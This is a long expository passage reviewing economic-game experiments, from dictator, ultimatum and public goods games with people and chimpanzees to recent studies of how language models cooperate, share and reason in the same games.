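Upbringing complicates all of these comparisons. Children grow up among adults who ask them to share, and the people who test them belong to their own species. Captive chimpanzees get their meals from keepers and seldom need each other's help to eat. Brocard and colleagues argue that captive chimpanzees may therefore not show the willingness to help seen in wild chimpanzees, which hunt and defend territory together. To separate the effects of species and circumstances, researchers would have to give the same test to groups of apes that depend on each other to different degrees.

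## Economic games with people and chimpanzees

Economic games let researchers offer thousands of people in different countries the same choice. In most experiments, researchers pay players real money and keep them anonymous, so someone who gives to a stranger can't expect thanks or a favour in return.

### What people do

Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28% of the sum. Few people give the average, because choices cluster at nothing and at half, as Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) point out in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*.

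In the ultimatum game, where the responder can reject the proposer's offer, proposers offer about 40% and responders reject about 16% of offers, according to a 2004 meta-analysis by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues. The 12-point gap between the two games roughly measures how much proposers give because they fear rejection. Fear doesn't explain the whole offer, since Capraro and colleagues cite studies in which proposers offered more than they thought they needed to.

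Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin's 2011 meta-analysis of the trust game found that investors send about half their money and trustees return about 37% of what they could. If the experimenter triples the money sent, an investor who sends 10 units gets back about 11, a small profit. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis found an average cooperation rate of 47% in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma.

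| Game | A selfish player who expects others to be selfish | What people do on average |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Gives nothing | Give 28% |
| Ultimatum | Offers the minimum, accepts anything | Offer 40%, reject 16% of offers |
| Trust | Sends nothing, returns nothing | Send 50%, return 37% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Cooperate a little under half the time |
| Public goods | Contributes nothing | Contribute about half at first, then less |

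Many economists explain these results by adding a dislike of inequality to self-interest. In a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a player's satisfaction with the outcome of a two-player game is

own payoff − α × (amount by which she is behind) − β × (amount by which she is ahead).

A dictator with $10 who gives away one more dollar loses $1 but reduces her lead by $2. She therefore gives half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below, which fits the two clusters. A responder offered a share s of the money is behind by 1 − 2s if she accepts, so she rejects if s is less than α(1 − 2s). With α = 1, she rejects any offer below a third.

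### Taking, leaving and wording

The economist John List found a result that this model can't explain. He gave each dictator $10 and each recipient $5, and let the dictator give the recipient up to $5. About 70% gave something, most commonly $2.50, which left both players with $7.50. When List also allowed dictators to take $1 from the recipient, the cluster at $2.50 disappeared. The most common choice was then to give nothing, and only 20% took the dollar.

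Someone who prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing should still prefer it when she is offered a third option that she doesn't use. No value of β produces the change, and neither does any other preference that depends only on how much money each person ends up with. A more likely explanation is that giving nothing is the meanest possible choice in the ordinary game, but looks fairly decent when one could have taken money.

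Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, Engel's meta-analysis reported no significant effect of allowing dictators to take, but Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed its data in 2014 and found that the option to take substantially reduced giving.

In an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes, some dictators paid $1 of their $10 to avoid playing the game. They could have played, kept the same $9 and given the recipient $1. They seem to have cared more about not being asked to share than about the recipient getting money.

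The wording of a game also affects how people play it. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which people cooperated at different rates depending on whether the experimenter called a prisoner's dilemma "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". Responders were more likely to turn down an ultimatum offer when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff", even though the payoffs were the same under both descriptions.

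Capraro and colleagues conclude that people have moral preferences, meaning that they want to do what they think is right. They also conclude that wording affects what people think is right. A person who gives because it seems right can be sincere, but may care little about what the money does for the recipient.

### Conditional cooperation and punishment

In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked players in a public goods game how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and about 30% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) gives the usual shares as about 50–55% conditional cooperators and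 20–30% free riders.

This mixture can explain why cooperation declines. Suppose a group has one free rider and three conditional cooperators, who each contribute 10 tokens in the first round and then match their groupmates' average contribution from the previous round. Their contributions fall from 10 to 6.7, then 4.4, then 3.0, although none of them has become more selfish. A dislike of inequality could produce this conditional cooperation. In the four-player game described earlier, where each token returns 0.4 to everyone, a player with β above 0.6 will match her groupmates' contributions but won't exceed them.

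In 2002 Fehr and Gächter tested whether punishment could stop the decline in contributions. They had 240 students play a public goods game for six rounds with punishment and six without. In the punishment rounds, players saw what their groupmates had contributed and could pay one unit to reduce any groupmate's earnings by three. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it, and more than 80% of the students punished someone at least once.

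The earlier example shows why punishment works. A lone free rider in a group with three full contributors ends with 44 tokens, instead of the 32 she would get by contributing. If the other three each spend 2 tokens on punishing her, she loses 18 and ends with 26. But each punisher would keep more tokens by letting the other two punish her, so punishment is itself a public good.

No two students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment met more than once, so a punisher could not benefit if the free rider behaved better later. The free rider's next groupmates did benefit, which is why Fehr and Gächter called the punishment altruistic. The word describes the punishment's effect better than its motive, since a student who paid to punish a free rider may simply have been angry.

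Punishment also occurs in other species. Cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish, sometimes cheat by biting off the client's mucus. Bshary and Raihani write that clients that can visit only one cleaning station chase the cheat, while clients with a choice go elsewhere. Larger male cleaners also punish a female partner for cheating a client they are inspecting together. The male has an interest in keeping the client, unlike a student who punishes a free rider they will never see again.

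### Differences between societies

Most of these players were students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results in 2001. Average offers ranged from about 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to nearly 60% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Machiguenga responders accepted almost every offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

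Offers varied with how much people in a society gained from working with non-relatives and how much they bought and sold in markets. Together these explained about two-thirds of the variation between groups, whereas a player's own age, sex or wealth explained little. In Lamalera, a man can't catch a whale alone, and crews divide the meat by elaborate rules. The players may have treated the unfamiliar game like something they already knew how to do.

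Fifteen societies is a small sample for testing two predictors. A second round of studies, published in 2010, measured market integration more precisely, as the share of its calories that a household bought. Greater market integration was again associated with larger offers, as was belonging to a world religion, and people in larger communities punished more. The direction of causation is still unclear, because people might learn to deal fairly with strangers by trading in markets, or markets might grow more easily where people already do.

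*Social preferences across different populations* notes that Henrich and colleagues found lower ultimatum offers in societies where markets matter less, while Engel's meta-analysis suggests larger dictator gifts there. The paper identifies only three earlier cross-country studies that compared offers in both games. Without such comparisons, researchers can't easily tell whether people in market societies are more generous or more worried about rejection.

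Punishment also works better in some places than others. In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran the punishment game with students in 16 cities. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed more than the punisher had, and punishment raised cooperation much less there.

Learned norms explain differences this large better than a universal instinct for generosity does, but the differences don't show that the norms spread through competition between groups, as the theory of cultural group selection proposes.

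### Do the players understand the game?

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West argue that many players in public goods games contribute at first because they misunderstand the payoffs, then stop as they learn that contributing loses them money. Researchers have long suspected that confusion plays some part. In a 1995 experiment, James Andreoni attributed about half of cooperation to kindness and half to confusion, according to *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020).

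One test is to replace the other players with computers, which get no benefit from a contribution. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people fell into the same types when playing with computers as with humans, including "conditional cooperators" who matched the computers' contributions. People who misunderstood the game also cooperated more.

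Burton-Chellew and Guérin ran a larger version with 616 participants in Switzerland, using the four-player game with 20 tokens each. Participants first played one round with computers that chose at random, and were told that their decision would not affect anyone else's earnings. Even so, 82% contributed, and the average contribution was 41% of their tokens. When they then played with people, they started at about 47%, only about six percentage points higher.

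Afterwards, the researchers asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should consider what the others contribute. The answer is no, because each token returns only 0.4 to its owner whatever the others do. Only 25% answered correctly. When asked about their motives, 60% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible or to make more than the others, 28% had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% had wanted to help the group.

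In the games played with people, the researchers also varied what players learned after each round. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% over nine rounds among players who saw only their own earnings, but from 47% to 29% among those who saw only what their groupmates gave. If disappointment with free riders drove the decline, contributions should have fallen steeply among players who saw what their groupmates gave. Contributions also fell faster when these players were shown their own earnings as well, although players who understood the game could have worked out their earnings themselves.

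Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, which is too strong. Contributions fell by 0.9 points more per round among players who saw what others contributed than among those who saw nothing, and the statistical uncertainty allows for a difference of about two points. That would be as large as the effect they found for earnings.

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, analysed 237 published games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. If players learn from their earnings, they should learn faster when their own choice has more influence on what they earn. In a group of N players where each token returns m to everyone, a player's share of influence over her possible earnings is

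(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

With m = 0.4, this is 43% in a group of three but only 12% in a group of twelve, where other people's contributions hide the effect of her own. Contributions did fall faster in games that gave players more influence. The same happened when participants put money into a "black box" without knowing that other people were involved. In groups of three with m = 0.4, their contributions dropped from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds, while in groups of twelve they ended at just over half.

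Burton-Chellew and West also looked at ten games in which each token a player contributed returned more than one token to that player. Selfish and altruistic players should both contribute everything, but people started by contributing about 66%. Altruism can't explain why they held back, though some may have done so out of spite.

### The replies

If people cooperate because they are confused, they should cooperate less when told how to maximise their income. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told about half of 93 students that contributing nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and explained why. In a one-off decision, these students contributed an average of 8.0 of their 20 tokens, compared with 9.2 among the other students, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the informed students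 were conditional cooperators and 18% were free riders.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only a drop of about 3.8 tokens or more. But 8 tokens is 40% of the endowment, and these students had just read that giving tokens away would lose them money. Some may not have understood this, as the students still got about a fifth of the control questions wrong before seeing the correct answers.

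Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more thoroughly and then had them play with humans or computers. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with humans, and the mix of player types also differed. Wang and colleagues suggest that people contributed when playing with computers mainly because they apply social norms even to machines.

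Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that in one of Wang's experiments, 74% of participants still got Burton-Chellew's question wrong after the training. These participants may have believed that their own contribution could influence what others gave in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, and that people still gave substantial amounts to computers.

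However, giving to computers is a poor measure of confusion. Among the participants who answered Burton-Chellew and Guérin's question correctly, 49% had contributed in a second round with computers shortly before the question. They apparently understood the payoffs and gave anyway, perhaps out of habit or because they thought contributing was the point of the game. Subtracting contributions to computers from contributions to humans would therefore remove some habitual cooperation along with the mistakes.

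Burton-Chellew and West are right to criticize the common practice of treating a 50% contribution as a measure of altruism, but this does not justify their broader conclusion that humans in general are not altruistically motivated to benefit others. Learning can explain why contributions fall, but not why well-trained people give more to humans than to machines. People in dictator games also give money away, even though they can easily see that this leaves them with less.

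### Intuition and deliberation

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people cooperate more when they have less time to think. In one of their experiments, players who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more to a public good than players who had to wait at least 10 seconds. Rand and colleagues proposed that people develop a cooperative first response because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and that reflection can override this response in an anonymous game.

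In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment. When they compared everyone assigned to each condition, the players under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait. In the original data, analysed the same way, the players under time pressure contributed 8.6 points more.

The laboratories did find a difference of about 10 points when they counted only players who had kept to the time limits, as the original analysis did. But about two-thirds of the players under time pressure had missed the deadline. With those players excluded, the analysis compares only the quick deciders in one group with nearly everyone in the other. Quick deciders may be more cooperative for reasons other than time pressure, since they may have found the decision easy because they already wanted to contribute.

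*The Collective Benefits of Feeling Good and Letting Go* analysed what 4,218 players in earlier online games had written about how they decided, and linked cooperation to a combination of positive emotion and low inhibition. Players wrote these accounts after choosing, so they may have been explaining their choice as much as reporting what led to it. The idea that intuition favours cooperation could still be right, but time-pressure experiments no longer provide good evidence for it.

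### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested chimpanzees in a simplified ultimatum game in 2007. The proposer chose between two trays, each with ten raisins divided between the players, and pulled the chosen tray halfway. The responder could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it, in which case neither got anything. One tray always gave the proposer eight raisins and the responder two. The split on the other tray varied, and could be equal, for example, or give the proposer everything.

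Chimpanzee proposers mostly chose the tray with eight raisins for themselves, even when they could have split the food equally. Responders accepted nearly every offer that contained any food. In a similar game with people, 44% of responders rejected an 8–2 split when the proposer could have chosen 5–5, but only 9% did so when the alternative was 10–0. People were therefore reacting to the proposer's alternatives as well as the amount offered. The chimpanzees' rejections did not vary with the alternative in this way, and Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees act as rational maximisers of their own food.

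Darby Proctor and colleagues, including Frans de Waal, reached a different conclusion in 2013. Six chimpanzees chose between two tokens. One gave each player three pieces of banana, and the other gave the chooser five and the partner one. When the partner could not affect the outcome, choosers favoured the 5–1 token. When the partner had to hand the token to the experimenter before anyone got food, choosers picked the equal token more often. Twenty young children behaved in broadly the same way.

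The two studies had mostly similar results for responders, since no partner in Proctor's experiment ever refused a token, but different results for proposers. Jensen and colleagues objected that Proctor's partners may not have known they could refuse. Since no partner refused, a selfish chooser also couldn't learn from experience that the 5–1 token was risky. Proctor's team could answer that chimpanzees understand tokens more easily than trays and rods, and that choosers may anticipate a partner's annoyance even if no partner has refused them in the experiment.

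A better test would first train responders to refuse offers and check that they understood the result of refusing. Proposers would then play with partners that accept everything and with partners that reject unequal offers. If proposers made more equal offers only to the second kind, they would be responding to the threat of rejection, which is instrumental cooperation. Equal offers to both kinds would be closer to fairness. That would be surprising, because Bshary and Raihani find no evidence that any nonhuman animal dislikes getting more than its partner, although some may dislike getting less.

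### How much of the giving is altruism

The dictator game is the best evidence of the five that people have other-regarding preferences, because the recipient can't retaliate and the choice is easy to understand. But if giving depended mainly on how much the recipient gains, adding an option to take a dollar should not make gifts disappear. Public goods games raise the same problem. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that people playing a single round didn't contribute more when their contributions were worth more to others. Only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, but Burton-Chellew and Guérin's results suggest that far more people misunderstand such games than realise it.

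How much people give in laboratory games may also be a poor guide to how much they cooperate elsewhere. Bshary and Raihani note that most of these experiments exclude language, shared goals and group identity, which people ordinarily use to cooperate, so the games may understate cooperation. The games may also overstate generosity, because players who have received free money from an experimenter may feel expected to share it.

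Two dictators may each give $3, one because she wants the recipient to have it and the other because she would feel mean otherwise. Paying them more or making them more anonymous changes how much they give but doesn't separate these motives. To do that, an experimenter would have to offer a way to avoid feeling mean that does nothing for the recipient. The dictators who paid to leave the game accepted an offer of this kind, which suggests that at least some laboratory gifts come from discomfort at refusing.

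## Economic games with language models

An experimenter can have a language model play an economic game by describing the rules in a prompt and reading the move from the reply. This costs little. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 51,906 trials with 25 models from seven developers for about $1,950.

The models played 38 games, including the five standard ones. They behaved similarly in coordination games and in competitive games such as auctions. They differed widely in the ten games that tested cooperation, most of which were versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In these ten games, GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. In the meta-analyses of human play that Affonso cites, the averages are near the middle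 of this range, with about 37% cooperation in one-round prisoner's dilemmas and contributions of about 38% in public goods games.

### The last round

Most of the cooperation games lasted ten rounds, and Affonso told the models so in advance. A player who defects in the final round can't be punished later, so a selfish player defects. If both players expect this, they gain nothing by cooperating in the ninth round, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People don't follow this reasoning all the way back to the first round, but only 10–20% cooperate in the last one.

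| Share of cooperative choices | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | Under 1% |

Affonso distinguishes models that keep cooperating to the end, models that defect only when the other player can no longer punish them, and models that defect throughout. Affonso interprets Claude Opus 4.6 as treating cooperation as valuable in itself, and Gemini 3 Pro as building a partner's trust and then exploiting it.

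The interpretation of Gemini 3 Pro is plausible, since a fall from 54% to exactly zero shows that the model used the round number. The interpretation of Claude is weaker. Opus 4.6 played close to tit-for-tat, cooperating after 93% of its partner's cooperative moves and only 4.5% of the partner's defections. A player that followed tit-for-tat without considering the round number would also cooperate about as often in round 10 as in round 9. Affonso acknowledges that these models may not apply backward induction.

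The models also faced different opponents. The nine most capable models played only against scripted strategies, such as tit-for-tat or always defecting, and played each one only once per game. The 16 cheaper models also played each other, five times per pairing. As a result, when Opus 4.6 responded to a partner's last move, that move had been cooperative 72% of the time, compared with only 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models.

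Haiku also reciprocates, so meeting more defectors lowered its score. If its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, Haiku's cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, compared with 68% for Opus. This estimate is rough because partners also respond to how a model plays, but it suggests that differences in partners account for nearly half of the gap between Haiku and Opus. They don't explain GPT-5 Nano's low score, since it cooperated after only 2% of its partners' cooperative moves.

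### Drift between generations

Successive versions of a model can cooperate at very different rates. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57% in Gemini 3 Flash.

Neither trend holds for the companies' larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 54% of the time, GPT-5.3 23% and GPT-5.4 48%. Google's rate dropped from 56% in Gemini 3 Pro to 36% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but it mainly separates Anthropic, whose models average 55%, from the other two companies. OpenAI's models average 28% and Google's 32%, a small difference compared with the range within each company.

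In Affonso's paper, defection rises from about 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini. This is less than double, so the figures don't support Affonso's warning that replacing the older model with the newer one would give a business an agent that defects 33 times more often. A business that tested the older model and liked how it treated suppliers would still have to test the new one.

Affonso suggests that the differences come from the training each developer adds after a model has learned to predict text. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models and did not vary their training. Affonso also found that models that cooperated more did not generally demand less in bargaining games, so a model that cooperates often in one kind of game may not do so in another.

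### Personas in the dictator game

Researchers who want a model to act more like a person often give it a persona. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) gave models personas with randomly chosen traits, such as age, sex, education, income and personality type, and had them play dictator games. Ma also varied whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards, and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it. The main comparison covered GPT-4o and models of several sizes from four openly available families, all released in 2024.

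Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half. People's gifts cluster there too, but people also choose many amounts in between. Ma then checked whether 14 features of the persona and the situation changed a model's gifts in the same direction as people's. Llama 3.1 405B matched people on ten features, and GPT-4o matched them on only two.

The effects of personas followed no clear pattern. A higher income made personas more generous in the Gemma and Llama families and less generous in the Phi and Qwen families. Making the persona female raised gifts in the largest and smallest Llama models, but not in the middle one. Changing the situation had more consistent effects. Like people, most models gave less when they could also take from the recipient, and eight of ten gave more to a stranger they would meet later.

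A model can match people poorly without being less generous. Ma points out that developers try to remove stereotypes from their models, so a model that ignores its persona's sex may be doing what they intended. Ma also discarded trials in which a model got the payoffs wrong. This left only 5% of the answers from one small Qwen model, so the results are weak evidence of how that model usually plays.

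### Generous offers and the fear of rejection

In the ultimatum game, some models offer more than half, which people rarely do. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models with imaginary sums from $10 to $10,000. They told each model that it was either playing for itself or advising a person, and that the responder was either a person or another AI. In separate trials, they asked for the lowest share a responder should accept.

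They describe three modes of play. In the payoff-maximising mode, which they name after the logical Mr Spock of *Star Trek*, a model offers little and accepts almost anything. In the human mode, it offers a fair split and rejects low offers. In the altruistic mode, it gives away considerably more than half.

| | Average offer | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
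| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a 32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

These averages hide large differences in how a single model behaves. Given $10 to split with another AI, Llama 3.3 70B offered roughly 90% when it played for itself but about 20% when it advised a person. Whether it appears generous or selfish therefore depends on whose money it is dividing.

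The models had to explain their offers, and the explanations focus on the risk of rejection. In one, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to make sure the other side accepted. In the abstract of a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk", which would make them closer to cautious bargaining than to altruism.

Fear of rejection may not explain the models' generous offers. In the earlier version, Araujo and Uhlig caution that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show what produced its offer. Every model also offered more on average than it would have demanded as a responder, so the fear would have to be greatly exaggerated. A model might settle on a generous number first and then mention rejection because people usually justify such offers that way.

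A better test is to compare a model's offers in the ultimatum game with its gifts in the dictator game, where nobody can reject them. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) made this comparison with ten models and 150 replies per condition. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game. The clearest case was DeepSeek-R1, which gave almost nothing as a dictator and, as a proposer, wrote out calculations of how little it could offer without being rejected. The risk of rejection can't explain the other five models' offers, because those models gave at least as much when nobody could refuse.

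Polachek and colleagues also tested the effect of stakes, using the instructions from a 2011 experiment in Northeast India. In that experiment, the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages, and people offered a smaller share as the sum grew. With imaginary sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees, only one of the ten models steadily lowered its ultimatum offers as the sum rose. When told that the player already had some wealth, most models offered less, although wealth made no significant difference among the people in India.

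Adding an instruction to make human-like decisions generally raised offers. Many of the affected models already offered more than people did in the original experiment, so the instruction made them less like those people.

### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025) argue in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that this makes models less cooperative. Their title echoes that of Rand and colleagues' 2012 time-pressure study, which other laboratories later failed to replicate.

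The first experiment tested a single model, GPT-4o, in a one-round public goods game for four players. Contributors got back only half of their own contribution. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first had to write 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also lowered cooperation sharply.

Li and Shirado then compared standard models with reasoning models from the same developer. Affonso's study contains three such comparisons, two of them with newer models.

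| | Games | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Public goods, one round | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | Public goods, one round | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Public goods, one round | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Ten cooperation games, mostly repeated | 31% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without and with thinking | Ten cooperation games, mostly repeated | 28.5% | 26.5% |
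| Claude Haiku 4.5 without and with thinking | Ten cooperation games, mostly repeated | 40% | 39% |

In Affonso's games, reasoning made almost no difference to the newer models, and DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated slightly more than its standard one. Since DeepSeek-V3 and R1 appear in both studies with opposite results, newer training can't be the whole explanation. The difference between the games may matter more. In a single round, a player who wants points should defect, and reasoning makes this easier to see. Over ten rounds, reasoning can also show that defecting will provoke the other player.

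Repeating a game doesn't always lead to cooperation, however. Groups of four o1 models cooperated only about 20% of the time in Li and Shirado's ten-round version, though they did not know in advance that the game would continue. In groups of two o1 and two GPT-4o models, GPT-4o cooperated less over the rounds and o1 cooperated more, and the overall rate ended below 50%. The differences in Affonso's study may also have been small because the standard models often wrote out reasons too, so a thinking mode added less.

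It's also unclear whether reasoning made these models greedy. In an example Li and Shirado give of GPT-4o's planned steps, the last was to ensure its self-interest, a goal the prompt had never mentioned. The extra steps may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as how carefully it thought. In the dictator game, a greedy player needs no calculation to see that it should give nothing, yet o1 gave an average of 42 of its 100 points, compared with GPT-4o's 50.

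Reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in single-round games for some models from 2024 and early 2025. Li and Shirado's experiments don't support a general rule that models cooperate less when they are more capable or reason more, and the newer comparisons are evidence against it.

### Cooperation without adaptation

A model that always cooperates might care about the group, or it might do what looks like its share out of habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, separated these possibilities with a game in which contributing is sometimes pointless. Six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and in every round a player can pay nothing, 2 units or 4 units into a common pool. If the group has paid in at least 120 units by the end, all players keep what they have left; otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

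An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep

40 × (1 − p),

which is more than 20 when p is below 1/2 and less when p is above it. On average, then, a group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is low and by just reaching the target when it is high. If p is 0, a contribution costs the player money and benefits no one, because nobody receives the pool. Neither selfishness nor concern for the group can explain it.

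Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers, in groups of six copies of the same model. Four of the models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90% and none did when it was 10%.

Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, and only GPT-5.6 Luna kept its money. The researchers then stated the player's goal: "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

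| Average contribution out of 40 | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Contributing the same amount at every risk level above zero isn't necessarily a mistake, because a risk-averse player might reasonably give up 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything. Risk aversion can't justify contributing at zero risk, however.

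Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't seem to be the reason either. When asked separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more at a given risk, and changed their answer when the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount in the game. People in public goods games, by contrast, often contribute because they misunderstand the payoffs.

In groups made up of copies of one model, such habits can look like skilful teamwork. Six Gemini players each contributed 2 units per round, reached the target exactly and never failed. When the researchers replaced one of them with Qwen, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round and the Gemini players had not contributed extra to cover a shortfall. When playing with scripted partners, Qwen and Grok also kept contributing after the outcome was settled.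 Some of this may be due to arithmetic errors, since the prompt listed past contributions but not their total.

Within a group, the player who contributes least keeps the most. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs they had measured to simulate agents copying whichever model earns more. In a population of six agents, copying favoured Qwen, and at 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed freely, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. An operator who keeps the highest earner from a single team could therefore end up with worse teams.

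### Three objections

None of these studies overcomes the most basic objection, which is that nothing is at stake for the models. Changing $10 to $10,000 in a prompt changes some models' offers, but so does changing the description of the responder. By giving models a stated goal, Huynh and colleagues showed that an instruction can make most of them pursue points in at least some situations. This doesn't show that the models care about points without such an instruction.

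A second objection is that models' training data includes writing about these games. Affonso replaced the usual names of the options with letters such as J and F, but the payoffs in one of the games were the textbook 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model could easily recognise. Li and Shirado concealed that their public goods game would repeat, partly because models may have learned from their training data that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. Araujo and Uhlig think that copying from the literature plays little or no role, but they base this on the models' explanations, which they elsewhere warn against trusting. Some of those explanations recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a game with one round, which looks a lot like imperfect copying from the literature.

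Huynh and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point. After they removed the game's name and its references to a climate account and a disaster, most models still contributed even at zero risk. They also failed to reproduce the best-known human result from the game, that groups succeed more often when the risk is high. The models were evidently not repeating that experiment's results, though they may still have learned from human writing that a fair player pays an equal share.

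The objection about wording has the most evidence. Models gave different amounts when they were assigned Ma's personas, asked to be human-like, or asked to advise rather than play. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the goal and the model's personality but did not do so at scale, so nobody knows how far the 71.5% and 1.5% figures depend on one style of prompt. When Huynh and colleagues rephrased the prompt in two ways, four models' contributions barely changed, but Grok's fell from 35 units to 21 under one rephrasing. Some behaviors therefore persist when the prompt is reworded, but researchers can't tell which without testing them.

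### Matching the human average

Language models sometimes reproduce human averages well. Affonso cites research in which appropriately calibrated models matched the overall pattern of human cooperation in several classic games. This match could be useful for quickly forecasting how a crowd will behave, but it is poor evidence that a model has a human-like disposition, because very different players can have the same average.

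In Affonso's data, GPT-4.1 Mini, Ministral 14B and DeepSeek R1 cooperated 38.5%, 37.5% and 36.6% of the time, all close to the human average of 37% in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. Despite these similar averages, GPT-4.1 Mini was much less forgiving of defection than the other two. It cooperated 63% of the time after a partner cooperated and 6% after a partner defected, compared with 48% and 24% for Ministral and 51% and 23% for DeepSeek R1.

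Calibrating the prompts makes it even easier to match human results. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, a small Llama model gave away 49.1% of its budget when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. A researcher who used the first prompt 22% of the time and the second 78% of the time would get an average gift of 28%, the same as the human average in dictator games. The match would come entirely from the researcher's choice of prompts, and a different mix would match a different population.

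## Experiments that separate motive from behaviour

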